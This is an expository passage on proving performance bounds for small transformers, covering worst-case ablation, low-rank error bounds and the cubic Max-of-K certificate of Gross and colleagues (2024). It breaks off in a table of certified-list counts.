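# Proving how well a neural network performs: guarantees from worst-case error bounds and what they cost to compute

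## How a worst-case computation can prove a claim about an average

A performance guarantee for a neural network is a proved statement about how well one particular trained network does its job, for example that it gives the right answer on at least 95% of all possible inputs. A neural network is a function with many adjustable constants, called weights. Training sets the weights by repeated small corrections on examples, and nobody chooses them individually, so the finished network comes without any explanation of why it works. Engineers normally estimate how good it is by running it on a sample of inputs and counting the mistakes. The estimate is usually good, but there is a small probability that it is badly off. A correct proof removes this risk because the true figure cannot be lower than the proved one.

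Running a network on every possible input would prove exactly how well it performs, but this would take far too long outside of toy cases. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) worked out which algorithm small networks had learned for finding the largest number in a list, then used that knowledge to shorten the proof. The field that works out such algorithms from a network's weights is called mechanistic interpretability, and the resulting account is a mechanistic interpretation. Gross and colleagues aimed to prove a statement about one specific network over all of its inputs, whereas most earlier proofs about neural networks concerned either a training procedure in general or one network's behaviour in a small region around a given input.

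The hope behind this work is that developers could one day ship powerful AI systems with formal proofs of their behaviour. Gibson, Gross and colleagues (2024) call such proofs "the highest standard of trustworthiness" in *Compact Proofs*, a talk at the Topos Institute.

### The claim and the two parts of its proof

Write M for the network, x for an input and l for the correct answer to it (the label). Let D be a probability distribution over pairs of input and label, and let f be a scoring function that compares the network's output with the label. Every theorem of this kind has the form

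E f(l, M(x)) ≥ b

where E stands for the average over pairs drawn from D. The number b is the bound. If f is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average of f is the network's accuracy, and the theorem puts a floor under the accuracy. Gross and colleagues used this score throughout, with a D that makes every input equally likely.

When the quantity should be small, such as a loss, the proof gives an upper bound instead of a lower one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *Evaluating Explanations*, a philosophical study of what makes a good explanation of a network, that the argument is otherwise the same. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) uses an upper bound because it bounds the error of a tool that extracts features from a language model.

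The proof consists of a computation C and an argument Q. C takes the network's weights and returns a number. Q is ordinary mathematics, and it establishes that for every possible setting of the weights, giving some network M′,

C(M′) ≤ E f(l, M′(x)).

Running C on the actual network M then produces b. The full proof is Q plus a trace of the run, which is a log of its arithmetic steps. A computation with this property, together with its trace, is a certificate. Its bound is sound, meaning that it is certain to hold for every case it covers.

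Q covers every setting of the weights. Whoever designs C usually chooses its steps based on a belief about how the network works, but Q doesn't depend on that belief. If the belief is false, or if C is run on a network with random weights, C will return a low number, perhaps zero, but that number will still be a valid lower bound. Because Q is general, it also needs to be written only once. Gross and colleagues trained 151 networks from different random starting points and ran the same computations on all of them.

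Gross and colleagues measure the length of such a proof by the length of the trace, which is the amount of computation needed to run C. They ignore Q because any reasonable Q is short compared with even the list of the network's weights. They report the amount of computation as a growth rate and as a count of floating-point operations (FLOPs), the additions and multiplications a computer performs. Growth rates use notation such as O(n²), which means that for large n, doubling n multiplies the computation by about four. The choice of formal system hardly matters if checking a proof takes time proportional to its length, as it should in standard set theory. In some systems, such as Martin-Löf type theory, a short proof can require a long computation to check, so for those one counts the checker's steps instead.

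The length of a proof includes only the work of checking it, not the work of finding it. For example, finding the factors of 8,051 by hand takes some searching, but checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051, which proves that 8,051 is not prime, takes one multiplication. Similarly, a certificate that runs in a second may depend on weeks of human study of the network, and the FLOP count includes none of that study.

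### From worst cases to an average

C works with worst cases, yet the theorem is about an average. The link between the two is a division of the inputs into groups. Let the groups cover all inputs without overlapping, and let group i have probability pᵢ under D. Find a number mᵢ that is no larger than the score of the worst member of group i. The average score inside a group cannot be lower than its worst score, so

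E f(l, M(x)) ≥ p₁m₁ + p₂m₂ + … + pₙmₙ.

Suppose there are ten groups of equal probability and the score is accuracy. For eight of the groups, C proves that the network answers every input correctly, so m is 1. For the other two, C proves nothing, so m is 0. The average of m is 0.80, so the theorem guarantees an accuracy of at least 0.80. The true accuracy is 1.00 if the network answers every input in the two uncertified groups correctly, and exactly 0.80 if it fails on all of them.

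Under this way of counting, a group of a million inputs scores zero if the network gets even one of them wrong, or if it gets them all right but C cannot show it. A good grouping therefore puts together inputs that the network treats alike, and an interpretation of the network can help identify them. For example, if somebody has found that the network's answer hardly depends on the order of the numbers in a list, then all orderings of the same list can share a group without weakening the guarantee much, and C has far fewer cases to check.

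Running the network on every member of a group to find the worst one would save no computation. A proof can instead use a relaxation, which is a larger, simpler set of cases that includes all the real ones. A lower bound for the larger set also holds for the real cases, and if the set is well chosen, we can tell in advance where its worst case must lie.

Suppose one part of a network outputs a weighted average of the numbers 2, 5 and 7. The three weights are never negative and sum to 1, but they depend on the input in some complicated way. If we ignore that dependence and allow any such weights, the lowest possible output is 2, with all the weight on the 2, and the highest is 7, with all the weight on the 7. Checking three cases therefore bounds the output for every input, however many inputs there are. But suppose the network never actually puts more than half of the weight on the 2. Then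 the true minimum is at least 3.5, which is half of 2 plus half of 5. The lower bound of 2 is still correct, but it is loose because it comes from a set of weights that the network never produces.

Gross and colleagues give the general recipe. For each group, they define a set of relaxed inputs and a simpler function on that set, such that every real input has a relaxed counterpart at which the function does not exceed the real score. They then prove in Q that if the function stays above some level at a few boundary cases, it stays above that level everywhere in the set. C only has to evaluate those cases using the network's weights. It doesn't have to search for the extreme value on every run, as a numerical optimiser would, because the mathematician has already worked out on paper where to look.

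### The two extreme proofs and the line between them

The certificate that takes the least compute ignores the weights and returns 0. Its Q is one line long, because no accuracy is below 0%. The bound is vacuous, meaning true but useless. Brute force is the other extreme, where C runs the network on every input and reports the share of correct answers. Q is again one line, since the two sides of the inequality are equal by definition. The bound is as tight as possible, but computing it takes an enormous amount of compute. Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat the log of such a run as a valid but poor explanation of the network, because it includes everything without compressing any of it.

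Bounds between those of the empty proof and brute force can be had without understanding the network, by running it on a fraction of the inputs and counting every unchecked input as wrong. This is sound for the same reason as with the ten groups. If the true accuracy is 96% and one checks a quarter of the inputs, chosen without regard to how the network does on them, the bound is about 0.24. Checking half gives about 0.48. Plotted against the amount of computation, these bounds lie on a straight line from the empty proof to brute force.

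That line is the baseline a cleverer certificate has to beat. Gross and colleagues drew it in their conference slides, which share the title of their paper, *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They hypothesized that understanding the network's structure would lift the bound above the line. In *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the project, considered the plot of proof length against bound the most interesting thing in the paper.

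The baseline is easy to beat when the set of inputs is large. With a thousandth of the compute that brute force needs, it certifies about a thousandth of the accuracy. A certificate can therefore beat the baseline by a wide margin and still give a guarantee that nobody would want to rely on, so one has to look at the bound itself as well as its distance from the baseline.

Gross and colleagues compare certificates across networks by their tightness, which is the bound divided by the true score. A perfect bound has a tightness of 1. If a network's true accuracy is 0.60, a bound of 0.57 has a tightness of 0.95, and most of the gap between the bound and 1 comes from the network's own errors. Tightness is a measure for researchers and is not part of the guarantee. Calculating it requires the true score, which a certificate that takes little compute does not provide. The researchers computed the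 true score by brute force for very small networks and estimated it by statistical sampling for larger ones.

There is a tradeoff between keeping a proof short and making its bound tight. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest judging an explanation by whether it improves this tradeoff, allowing either a tighter bound with the same amount of computation or the same bound with less.

### Worst-case ablation

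Researchers who interpret a network almost always explain only some of its parts and treat the rest as noise. They usually test whether the rest is unimportant by ablation, which means replacing those parts' values with something neutral, such as zeros, averages or values from another input, and checking whether the network still performs well. If it does, that is decent evidence for the interpretation. But it proves nothing about the original network, because the real values differ from the replacements and might hurt performance on some inputs.

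A proof has to allow for the most harm that the unexplained parts of a network could do, so Gross and colleagues replace those parts with whatever values would hurt performance most. They call this "pessimal ablation" (or, more plainly, worst-case ablation). If the network still gets an input right, it also gets it right with the real values, because they can't hurt performance more than the worst-case ones.

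Suppose the network answers correctly whenever a certain margin is positive, and the margin is the sum of an understood part and a remainder that nobody understands. For all inputs in some group, the understood part is at least 5. If a quick calculation shows that the remainder always lies between −3 and 3, the margin is at least 2, so the network is certified correct on the whole group. If a cruder calculation only places the remainder between −6 and 6, the margin could be as low as −1 and the group can't be certified, even if the remainder never drops below −0.5 on any input the network will see.

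The problem is worse with two remainders. Suppose each lies between −3 and 3, and no input makes both strongly negative at once. Unless Q contains a proof that this never happens, C has to set both to −3 together, and again it cannot certify the group. Certificates that take little compute lose much of their tightness this way, because they add up worst cases that never occur on the same input.

Gross and colleagues propose using the bound to grade an interpretation's faithfulness, meaning how closely it matches what the network really computes. A high bound from a short proof is hard to get unless the interpretation captures something real. A low bound may come from a false interpretation or from crude arithmetic about the remainder, as with the −6 above, and you cannot tell which from the bound alone.

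### The parts of a one-layer transformer

The networks in the original work are single-layer transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer reads a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words in a language model and whole numbers in the toy cases. The vocabulary has v different tokens, and the input is k tokens long, where k is the context length. Inside the network, each position in the sequence has a vector of d numbers, where d is the width of the model and is usually smaller than v.

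The vectors come from two tables of weights. The token embedding E has v rows, one for each token, and the position embedding P has k rows, one for each place in the sequence. If token t stands at position i, the vector there is

hᵢ = (row t of E) + (row i of P).

The next step is attention, which moves information between positions. In the toy cases only the last position matters, because the network gives its answer there. Four d × d matrices do the work. Two of them, the query matrix Wq and the key matrix Wk, produce a score for each position i:

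aᵢ = (h_last Wq) · (hᵢ Wk) / √d

Here h_last is the vector at the last position and the dot multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. A function called softmax then turns the k scores into weights that are positive and sum to 1:

wᵢ = exp(aᵢ) / (exp(a₁) + … + exp(aₖ))

Scores of 0, 1 and 2, for example, become weights of about 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. Each extra point multiplies the weight by about 2.7. Only differences between scores matter, so 100, 101 and 102 would give the same weights.

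The remaining two matrices, the value matrix Wv and the output matrix Wo, determine what the last position picks up from the positions it attends to. The network adds the result to the vector already there. Finally the unembedding U, a d × v matrix, converts this vector into v numbers called logits, one for each token in the vocabulary, and the token with the largest logit is the answer. Written out in full,

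logits = (w₁h₁ + … + wₖhₖ) Wv Wo U + h_last U.

This formula has three routes. The QK route runs through Wq and Wk and sets the weights w, which determine which tokens the model attends to. The OV route runs through Wv, Wo and U and determines what the model copies from those tokens. The direct path is the last term, h_last U, which bypasses the attention head (the matrices Wq, Wk, Wv and Wo).

Apart from the softmax, the steps on each route are multiplications by fixed matrices, which can be multiplied together ahead of time. The product E Wv Wo U is a table with v rows and v columns. Each row belongs to a token and lists how much attending to that token raises or lowers each possible answer. C can look up contributions in such tables without running the network. The softmax is harder to handle, but in the formula it only supplies the weights of a weighted average, and the example with 2,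 5 and 7 showed one way to bound such an average.

The network is right about an input exactly when every wrong token's logit is smaller than the right token's. So C computes an upper limit, over a group of inputs, on the largest wrong logit minus the right one. If the limit is below zero, the whole group is certified. Because the logits are a sum over routes, C can bound each route separately and add the bounds. As already described, this assumes that all the routes are at their worst together, which can make the limit looser.

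The possible savings in computation are large. Brute force has to check all vᵏ inputs. With a vocabulary of v = 1,000 tokens and a context of k = 4, that is a trillion inputs, and each further token of context multiplies the number by 1,000. Building a v × v table from a v × d matrix and a d × v matrix takes about v²d multiplications, or a hundred million for a width of d = 100, whatever the context length. The computation for a certificate that uses only such tables therefore grows as a small power of v, such as v² or v³, rather than as vᵏ.

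### Singular values and low-rank approximation

For a large vocabulary, even a v × v table takes a lot of computation to write out, but some tables have a simple pattern that lets C avoid writing them out. The simplest pattern is a column of numbers times a row of numbers, where each entry is the product of one number from the column and one from the row. A matrix like this has rank one and takes only 2v numbers to store, compared with v² for a general table.

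Every matrix is a sum of rank-one patterns. The singular value decomposition (SVD) is a standard way to find such a sum, with the patterns sorted by strength. Each pattern's strength is called its singular value. A low-rank approximation keeps the strongest one or two patterns and treats the rest as error.

The matrix with rows (10, 9) and (9, 10) has singular values 19 and 1. The strong pattern, which corresponds to 19, is a matrix with 9.5 in all four places. Subtracting it from the original leaves rows (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5), so the strong pattern alone gives every entry to within 0.5.

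Low-rank approximation usually discards the remainder, but a certificate has to account for it because the bound must hold for the real matrix. A limit on the remainder's size is enough, and the singular values give one with little computation. No entry of the remainder can be larger in absolute value than its top singular value, here 1, and two entries in the same row can differ by at most √2 times that value, here about 1.41. In the example, the largest entry is actually 0.5 and the largest difference within a row is 1. The limits are correct but somewhat pessimistic because they don't take the individual entries into account. The limit on differences within a row is the useful one for attention, because each row of attention scores belongs to one attending token and softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Gross and colleagues use the √2 rule in some of their certificates.

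Using the SVD saves no computation on a two-by-two matrix, but it saves a lot on the tables inside a transformer when the vocabulary size v is much larger than the width d. Each table is the product of a v × d matrix and a d × v matrix. Its SVD can be computed from those two matrices in about vd² steps, whereas multiplying them out would take about v²d. The reported FLOP counts are lower still because they include only the work of verifying a proposed SVD, following the rule that the work of discovery isn't counted.

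### What the guarantee leaves open

The theorem's relevance depends on the choice of f and D. The score must have an exact definition, such as whether the network outputs the largest number in the list. "Gives a helpful answer" has no exact definition, so a proof would have to use a substitute for helpfulness, and it could be correct without showing that the answers are helpful.

The bound is easy to recompute for a different distribution over the same inputs, because the groups stay the same and only their probabilities change. The new bound may be much lower. If the two uncertified groups in the ten-group example hold 60% of the probability in practice, the bound falls from 0.80 to 0.40. If an adversary picks the inputs, they can all come from an uncertified group, and the bound is zero. Gross and colleagues warn that a certificate built for one distribution may devote too little computation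 to inputs that are common under another. The theorem does not cover inputs outside the original set, such as longer lists. That set can be infinite, because a computer can still work out the exact average over some infinite sets under technical conditions (the set must be compact in a suitable sense and the probabilities computable).

Other scores need a little more work. Log-loss, the usual training objective, penalises a network for placing little confidence in the right answer, and it depends on the same logit differences as accuracy does. Extending the proof to log-loss is simple for brute force and for certificates that examine every group. It is harder for certificates that give up on some inputs. An abandoned input loses at most one point when the score is accuracy, but log-loss has no upper limit, so C needs a separate bound for those inputs. Gross and colleagues say that upper bounds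 on accuracy should be straightforward, mostly by exchanging minima and maxima.

The published proofs also have a gap. Q applies to real numbers with unlimited precision, but computers use floating-point numbers, which in the usual 32-bit format are rounded to about seven significant digits. This rounding affects both the computation of C and the network itself. Closing the gap would require proving that rounding shifts the output of C by less than some small amount ε and the network's average score by less than some ε′. The network as it runs on a computer would then have an expected score of at least b − ε − ε′. Gross and colleagues leave this to future work and expect that existing methods for verifying numerical software can handle it.

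They are probably right about that for C, because it is a fairly ordinary calculation. The network's score looks more sensitive to rounding when it measures accuracy. A rounding error of a millionth in a logit is harmless on nearly every input, but it can turn a right answer into a wrong one when two logits are almost tied, so a bound on ε′ has to include a bound on the number of near-ties. Without that step, the published figures are theorems about an idealised network with exact arithmetic, even though they were calculated with rounding.

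## Checking every input of a small transformer

Gross and colleagues tested their method on Max-of-K, a task in which a network is given K whole numbers and has to output the largest. One line of ordinary code solves this problem without a neural network. In their main experiment, K is 4 and the numbers run from 0 to 63, so the right answer for the list 12, 50, 31, 47 is 50.

They chose such a simple task because formal proof takes a lot of work before it yields anything. Programmers have verified very few large pieces of software, none of them comparable to a large transformer. The question was whether proving something about a network's behaviour can ever take less computation than running the network on every input, and they picked the simplest setting in which they could ask it. Four was the longest list length for which they could still check every input by brute force.

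### The networks and their training

Each network is a one-layer transformer with a single attention head and none of the nonlinear layers that most transformers place after attention. The vocabulary size v is 64, the context length k is 4 and the width d is 32. That makes 8,320 weights: 2,048 each in the token embedding and the unembedding, 128 in the position embedding, and 1,024 in each of the four attention matrices.

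Gross and colleagues trained each network on 384,000 random lists, which took less than an hour on an ordinary processor. There are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible lists, so training covered less than 2.5% of them. A network that had only memorised its training lists would fail on most of the others.

The 151 networks differ only in their random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. Their accuracy over all possible lists averaged 0.9992, with a standard deviation of 0.0015 between networks. An accuracy of 0.9992 means about 13,400 wrong answers. The standard deviation is almost twice the average shortfall from a perfect score, so some networks must make far more errors than others.

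### Rewriting the network as five tables

The division of the network into a QK route, an OV route and a direct path comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues. Gross and colleagues also separate the effect of the tokens from the effect of their positions.

The vector hᵢ is a row of E plus a row of P. Take the average of the four rows of P. Adding this average to every row of E gives a table Ē, and subtracting it from every row of P gives a table P̂. The two changes cancel, so

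hᵢ = (row tᵢ of Ē) + (row i of P̂)

where tᵢ is the token at position i. P̂ now contains only the differences between positions. The vector at the last position needs no such split when it does the attending, because its position never changes. Adding the last row of P to every row of E gives a table E_last that covers it completely.

Multiplying these tables by the network's weight matrices produces five new tables. Each is named after its product, with Q, K, V and O short for Wq, Wk, Wv and Wo. The sign ᵀ means that rows and columns are swapped.

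| Table | Product | Size | Meaning of one entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| EQKE | E_last Wq Wkᵀ Ēᵀ | 64 × 64 | How strongly the last token attends to a given token |
| EQKP | E_last Wq Wkᵀ P̂ᵀ | 64 × 4 | Adjustment to that attention for a given position |
| EVOU | Ē Wv Wo U | 64 × 64 | How much attending to a token raises or lowers a given logit |
| PVOU | P̂ Wv Wo U | 4 × 64 | Adjustment to that effect for a given position |
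| EU | E_last U | 64 × 64 | Effect of the last token on a given logit through the direct path |

Let q be the token at the last position. The attention score of position i is then

aᵢ = (EQKE[q, tᵢ] + EQKP[q, i]) / √d

Softmax turns the four scores into weights w₁ to w₄, and the logit for a possible answer j is

w₁(EVOU[t₁, j] + PVOU[1, j]) + … + w₄(EVOU[t₄, j] + PVOU[4, j]) + EU[q, j].

These formulas only do the multiplications in a different order, so they give the same logits as the original network for every list, apart from rounding.

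### How the networks find the largest number

Gross and colleagues plotted one network's tables as heat maps and used them to work out what the network was doing. They then checked the result by computing summary statistics for all 151 networks, and found that the networks worked in much the same way.

The rows of EQKE are nearly alike, and within each row the entries rise from token 0 to token 63. The network therefore attends more to larger numbers, almost regardless of which number comes last. The heat map shows faint bands, so attention focuses on large numbers slightly more for some last tokens than for others.

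EQKE is very close to rank one. Its largest singular value is about 7,800 on average and its second largest about 13, a ratio of roughly 620. The column of its rank-one pattern has one entry for each of the 64 possible last tokens. These entries are all about 0.124, close to the 1/8 they would be if they were exactly equal, since their squares have to add up to 1. The row has one entry for each token that the network can attend to, and these entries increase with the token. Some of the certificates that need less computation use this structure.

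After division by √d, the score rises by about 1.24 on average when the attended number goes up by one. Since softmax exponentiates the scores, a number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller. In the list 12, 50, 31, 47, the 50 gets about 98% of the attention and the 47 gets nearly all of the rest. If we replace the 47 with a 49, the 50 gets 77% and the 49 gets 23%.

EVOU then determines how the attended token changes the logit of each possible answer. Its largest entries lie on the diagonal, where the token and the answer are the same number. A diagonal entry exceeds the other entries in its row by about 21.7 on average, so attending to a 50 raises the logit for 50 far more than it raises most others. The OV route therefore copies the token that the head attends to. The gap between the diagonal entry and the largest other entry in its row is smaller than the average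 gap. In the network that Gross and colleagues studied most closely, this smaller gap is at least 7 for about 96% of lists, measured in the row for each list's largest number.

Copying fails for the smallest numbers, because the diagonal entry is the largest in its row only for tokens above roughly 6. This barely reduces accuracy, since it matters only when every number in the list is from 0 to 6, which is true of just 7⁴ = 2,401 lists (about one in 7,000). A training run of 384,000 random lists contains about 55 of them, which is probably why training did so little to correct the problem.

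The other three tables have much smaller entries. EU's entries are about 2.5 in size. In the closely studied network, EU slightly favours large answers, which fits the task, since 63 is the largest number in 1,024,255 lists and 0 is the largest in only one. It also slightly favours the last token itself as the answer. PVOU matters even less. After division by √d, the entries of EQKP average about 0.31, a quarter of the difference in score between neighbouring numbers.

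Gross and colleagues set EQKP to zero in every network to test whether it matters. The average accuracy went from 0.9992 to 0.9993, a change much smaller than the differences between networks. This is good evidence that the networks' attention to a number depends on its size and not on its place in the list.

A proof can't set EQKP to zero, though, because a small change in attention might matter on some lists. One example is 49, 49, 49, 50. With the average step of 1.24, the 50 gets 53% of the attention and the three 49s together get 47%. If each token also has the average lead of 21.7 in EVOU, the logit for 50 exceeds the logit for 49 by only about 1.5. If EQKP then lowered the score of the 50 by 0.31 relative to the 49s, the 49s would get 54% of the attention and the network would answer 49.

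These are average values, and an actual network may handle all such lists correctly. But only 252 lists have three copies of one number and one copy of the next number up, so getting them all wrong would barely lower the average accuracy. Anyone computing a certificate has to work out how much EQKP can worsen the network's output on these lists, or else count them as wrong.

### The brute-force certificate

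In the brute-force approach, C runs the network on every list, without any of this analysis, and checks whether the token with the largest logit is the largest number in the list. It then divides the number of correct answers by vᵏ.

The result is the exact accuracy, so it is both an upper and a lower limit. C treats the network as a black box, so it would work just as well if the network found the largest number in a different way. C could also record every list the network gets wrong, which a certificate based on worst cases generally can't do.

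The cost is the number of lists times the cost of one forward pass, meaning one run of the network on one input. Wu (2024), in *max of k Heuristic Estimator*, writes out the forward pass step by step for a network with the same architecture that finds the largest of ten different numbers. Multiplying an a × b matrix by a b × c matrix takes abc multiplications, so the sizes of Wu's matrices give the cost of each step:

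- Looking up the token embeddings, done as a multiplication of a k × v matrix by a v × d matrix, takes kvd multiplications.
- Applying the query, key, value and output matrices to all k positions takes 4kd².
- Computing the attention scores between all pairs of positions takes k²d, and so does forming the weighted averages.
- Converting the vectors at all k positions into logits takes kvd.

The total is 2kvd + 4kd² + 2k²d. The softmax and the additions don't change how it grows. Since d and k are both smaller than v in this setting, none of the terms grows faster than kvd, and one forward pass costs O(kvd). There are vᵏ lists, so the whole certificate costs

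vᵏ × O(kvd) = O(vᵏ⁺¹ · k · d),

which is the formula that Gross and colleagues report. It is somewhat generous, because a program could skip the logits at every position but the last.

An O-expression leaves out constant factors, and here they are large. With v = 64, k = 4 and d = 32, the expression vᵏ⁺¹kd equals 2³⁷, or about 137 billion. Gross and colleagues estimate that the computation actually takes about 2⁴⁷ FLOPs, or 140 trillion, roughly a thousand times as many.

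The constants in the forward pass account for only a small part of the difference. Putting the same sizes into the total above gives 33,792 multiplications per list and about as many additions, or about 2⁴⁰ operations for all the lists. Their figure of 2⁴⁷ is still more than a hundred times larger, presumably because of how their program does the calculation or counts its steps. They obtained their figures by running the code on "phantom tensors", arrays that have a shape but no contents, and adding up the approximate number of operations each step would need. The 2⁴⁷ is therefore an estimate for one particular program, and a more efficient program could do brute force with far fewer operations.

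The five tables would speed up this check. Once a program has computed them, it can handle each list by looking up four scores, applying softmax and adding up a few rows of numbers. This reduces the computation per list from O(kvd) to O(kv), which doesn't depend on the width d. But the program still has to go through all vᵏ lists, and a much faster certificate has to cover many lists with a single calculation.

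## A certificate whose cost grows with the cube of the vocabulary

Gross and colleagues cover all 16.8 million lists by examining about 179,000 cases. Each case is an especially simple list, and if the network answers the simple lists correctly, it is guaranteed to answer more complicated ones correctly too. They call this certificate the cubic proof because the computation grows with the cube of the vocabulary size v, whatever the length of the list.

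### The lead of a wrong answer

For a list with largest number m and last number q, the lead of a wrong answer j is the logit of j minus the logit of m. To certify the list, C must show that every wrong answer has a negative lead.

Subtracting the formula for m's logit from the formula for j's logit gives

lead of j = w₁(g(t₁) + r(1)) + … + wₖ(g(tₖ) + r(k)) + s

where

g(t) = EVOU[t, j] − EVOU[t, m]

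r(i) = PVOU[i, j] − PVOU[i, m]

s = EU[q, j] − EU[q, m].

Here g(t) measures how much attending to token t favours j over m, r(i) is the adjustment for position i, and s comes from the direct path. Because these networks copy the token they attend to, g(m) is usually strongly negative and g(j) strongly positive.

The weight wᵢ is proportional to exp(α(tᵢ) + β(i)). Here α(t) = EQKE[q, t]/√d is the part of the attention score that comes from the token, and β(i) = EQKP[q, i]/√d is the much smaller part that comes from the position.

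C can compute s exactly, because s depends only on q, m and j. The rest of the formula depends on all k tokens and their order, so it can take a different value for each of the vᵏ lists.

### Why putting all the attention on one token proves nothing

The simplest bound puts all the weight on the most extreme value, as in the earlier example with 2, 5 and 7. Here, that means putting all the attention on the most harmful token in the list. For the list 12, 50, 31, 47 and the wrong answer 47, that token is the 47, and the bound on the lead is about +21.7 with the average values from the OV route. The network actually gives the 50 about 98% of its attention, so 47 has no chance of winning, but the bound is calculated without using the actual attention.

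The same thing happens to every list that contains a number smaller than its maximum. The only possible exceptions are the 64 lists made of four identical numbers, which are 0.0004% of the total. Gross and colleagues give the resulting accuracy bound as 0%.

This relaxation includes weightings that softmax never produces. Each list has one set of weights, fixed by the scores of its tokens, and the largest number always gets some of the attention. A better relaxation has to account for how a list's tokens determine their weights. Slides from the Topos Institute (2024) describe the problem using two numbers for each smaller token: how bad it is to attend to that token, and how much attention it gets for a given last token.

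These two numbers can lead to different conclusions. Suppose the last number is a 5 that receives almost no attention, the largest number is 50, and the wrong answer being checked is 48. The round figures below are invented, but their pattern is realistic.

| Token t | Attention factor exp(α(t)) | Effect g(t) in favour of 48 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 12 | −20 |
| 49 | 3 | +10 |
| 48 | 1 | +20 |

Attending to a 48 does the most harm. But a 49 draws three times as much attention away from the 50. Leaving out the small terms for position and the direct path, the list 48, 48, 50, 5 gives the answer 48 a lead of

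(12 × (−20) + 2 × 1 × 20) / (12 + 2 × 1) = −14.3

and the list 49, 49, 50, 5 gives it a lead of

(12 × (−20) + 2 × 3 × 10) / (12 + 2 × 3) = −10.0.

So the 49s are worse for the network, although a 49 is the less harmful token to attend to.

### Replacing a mixed list with a pure one

The list 49, 48, 50, 5 gives 48 a lead of −11.9, between −14.3 and −10.0. Gross and colleagues proved that this always happens, and the whole certificate depends on it.

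A position is free if it is not the last one and does not hold the maximum, and the tokens in free positions are called fillers. A list is pure (a "pure sequence" in the literature) if all of its fillers are the same number. It then has at most three distinct tokens, namely the maximum, the last token and one filler. A pure list is adjacent to another list if it keeps that list's maximum and last token in place and uses one of its fillers in every free position. For example, the pure lists adjacent to 49, 48, 50, 5 are the two lists above. If the network is right on all the pure lists adjacent to a list, it is right on the list itself.

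To see why, write A for the token part of the lead, w₁g(t₁) + … + wₖg(tₖ), and define the pull of a token as

pull(t) = (g(t) − A) · exp(α(t)).

A token has a positive pull if attending to it favours the wrong answer more than the current average does. The pull is stronger if the token attracts more attention. Since A is a weighted average, the tokens above it and the tokens below it balance, and so

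exp(β(1)) · pull(t₁) + … + exp(β(k)) · pull(tₖ) = 0.

If we change some tokens but keep the old value of A in the formula for the pull, a positive sum means the average has gone up and a negative sum means it has gone down.

Copying the filler with the greatest pull into every free position can't lower the average, because each replacement leaves the sum unchanged or increases it. Likewise, copying the filler with the least pull can't raise the average. The mixed list's average therefore lies between the averages of two of its adjacent pure lists, so if the wrong answer has a negative lead in both of those, it also has one in the mixed list.

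In the example, A is −11.9. The pull of the 49 is 3 × 21.9, or about 66, and the pull of the 48 is 1 × 31.9, or about 32. The pull of the 50 is −97.5, which balances them. The 49 has a greater pull than the 48, and the list with two 49s is indeed the worse one.

Gross and colleagues prove the result by algebra, for two free positions at a time, and call it the convexity of softmax. They use "convexity" loosely. They need the worst case always to be at a corner of the set, here a pure list, so that the search can skip the interior. The proof holds for any numbers in the tables, so it can be part of Q.

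### Finding the worst order

A pure list with a given filler can have its maximum and filler tokens in several orders, and the order matters because β(i) gives some positions slightly more attention than others. Trying every order would multiply the number of cases by up to (k−1)!, which is only 6 for four tokens but grows extremely fast with k.

Gross and colleagues avoid this with a lemma about swapping two tokens. Suppose token x stands at position i and token y at position i′, and they change places. In terms of pull, the lemma is

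sign(change in A) = sign(β(i′) − β(i)) · sign(pull(x) − pull(y)).

The wrong answer gains if the token with the greater pull moves to the position that attracts more attention. Gross and colleagues state the lemma as two cases, both of which the pull covers. If x and y attract equal attention, only their g values matter, and the wrong answer gains when the more harmful token moves to the position that attracts more attention. If they attract different amounts, the swap also changes how much attention is left for the rest of the list, and the formula must account for the current average.

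Suppose in the example the first position multiplies attention by 1.2 and the others leave it unchanged. With the 49 first and the 48 second, the lead of 48 is −11.1, and swapping them lowers it to −11.5. The 49 has the greater pull, so putting it first is worse for the network, as the lemma predicts.

The lemma rules out most orders of a pure list. Line up the positions before the last one by β, from least favoured to most favoured, and suppose they hold 49, 50, 49. If the 49 has a greater pull than the 50, then swapping the 50 with the 49 on its left raises the lead. If the 50 has the greater pull, swapping it with the 49 on its right raises the lead. In both cases a worse order exists, so this one can't be the worst. (If the pulls are equal, the swaps change nothing and the tokens can be rearranged freely.)

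So in the worst order, all copies of the filler are together at one end of the line. C only has to try two orders, one with the fillers in the most favoured positions and one with them in the least favoured. In a working network the first should normally be worse, but the last token can shift the average enough to reverse this, so C evaluates both and keeps the higher lead. For a list of 20 tokens with nine fillers, this reduces the number of orders to check from 92,378 to two.

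### Bounding the positional terms separately

The swapping argument covers α, β and g, but it breaks down once the terms r(i) are included. A swap changes how much attention each position gets, so a gain through g could be offset by a loss through r. C therefore handles r separately, using the simple rule for weighted averages that was useless before:

w₁r(1) + … + wₖr(k) ≤ the largest r(i).

This calculates r as if all the attention went to the worst position, but calculates g with the real attention weights. No actual list behaves like this, but the entries of PVOU are so small that the exaggeration loosens the bound only slightly. Gross and colleagues mention that they could have proved a finer version but chose not to.

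Their interpretation of the networks had shown that position hardly matters, so they could expect to lose little by assuming the worst order and the worst positional term.

### Counting the certified lists

Let c be the number of free positions. For each choice of m, q and c, and for each filler from 0 to m−1, C tests the pure list with c copies of that filler, in its worst order. Let n be the number of fillers that pass. If all the fillers in a list with this m, q and c passed, the list is certain to be correct, because all of its adjacent pure lists passed.

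There are n choices for each free position, and the free positions can be any c of the k−1 positions before the last. The number of certified lists is therefore

(number of ways to choose c of k−1 positions) × nᶜ.

Suppose k = 4, the maximum is 10, the last token is 5, and all ten numbers below 10 pass every test. At least one of the first three positions must hold a 10, so c can be 0, 1 or 2.

| Free positions c | Ways to place them | Choices of filler | Certified lists |
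|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 10 | 30 |
| 2 | 3 | 100 | 300 |

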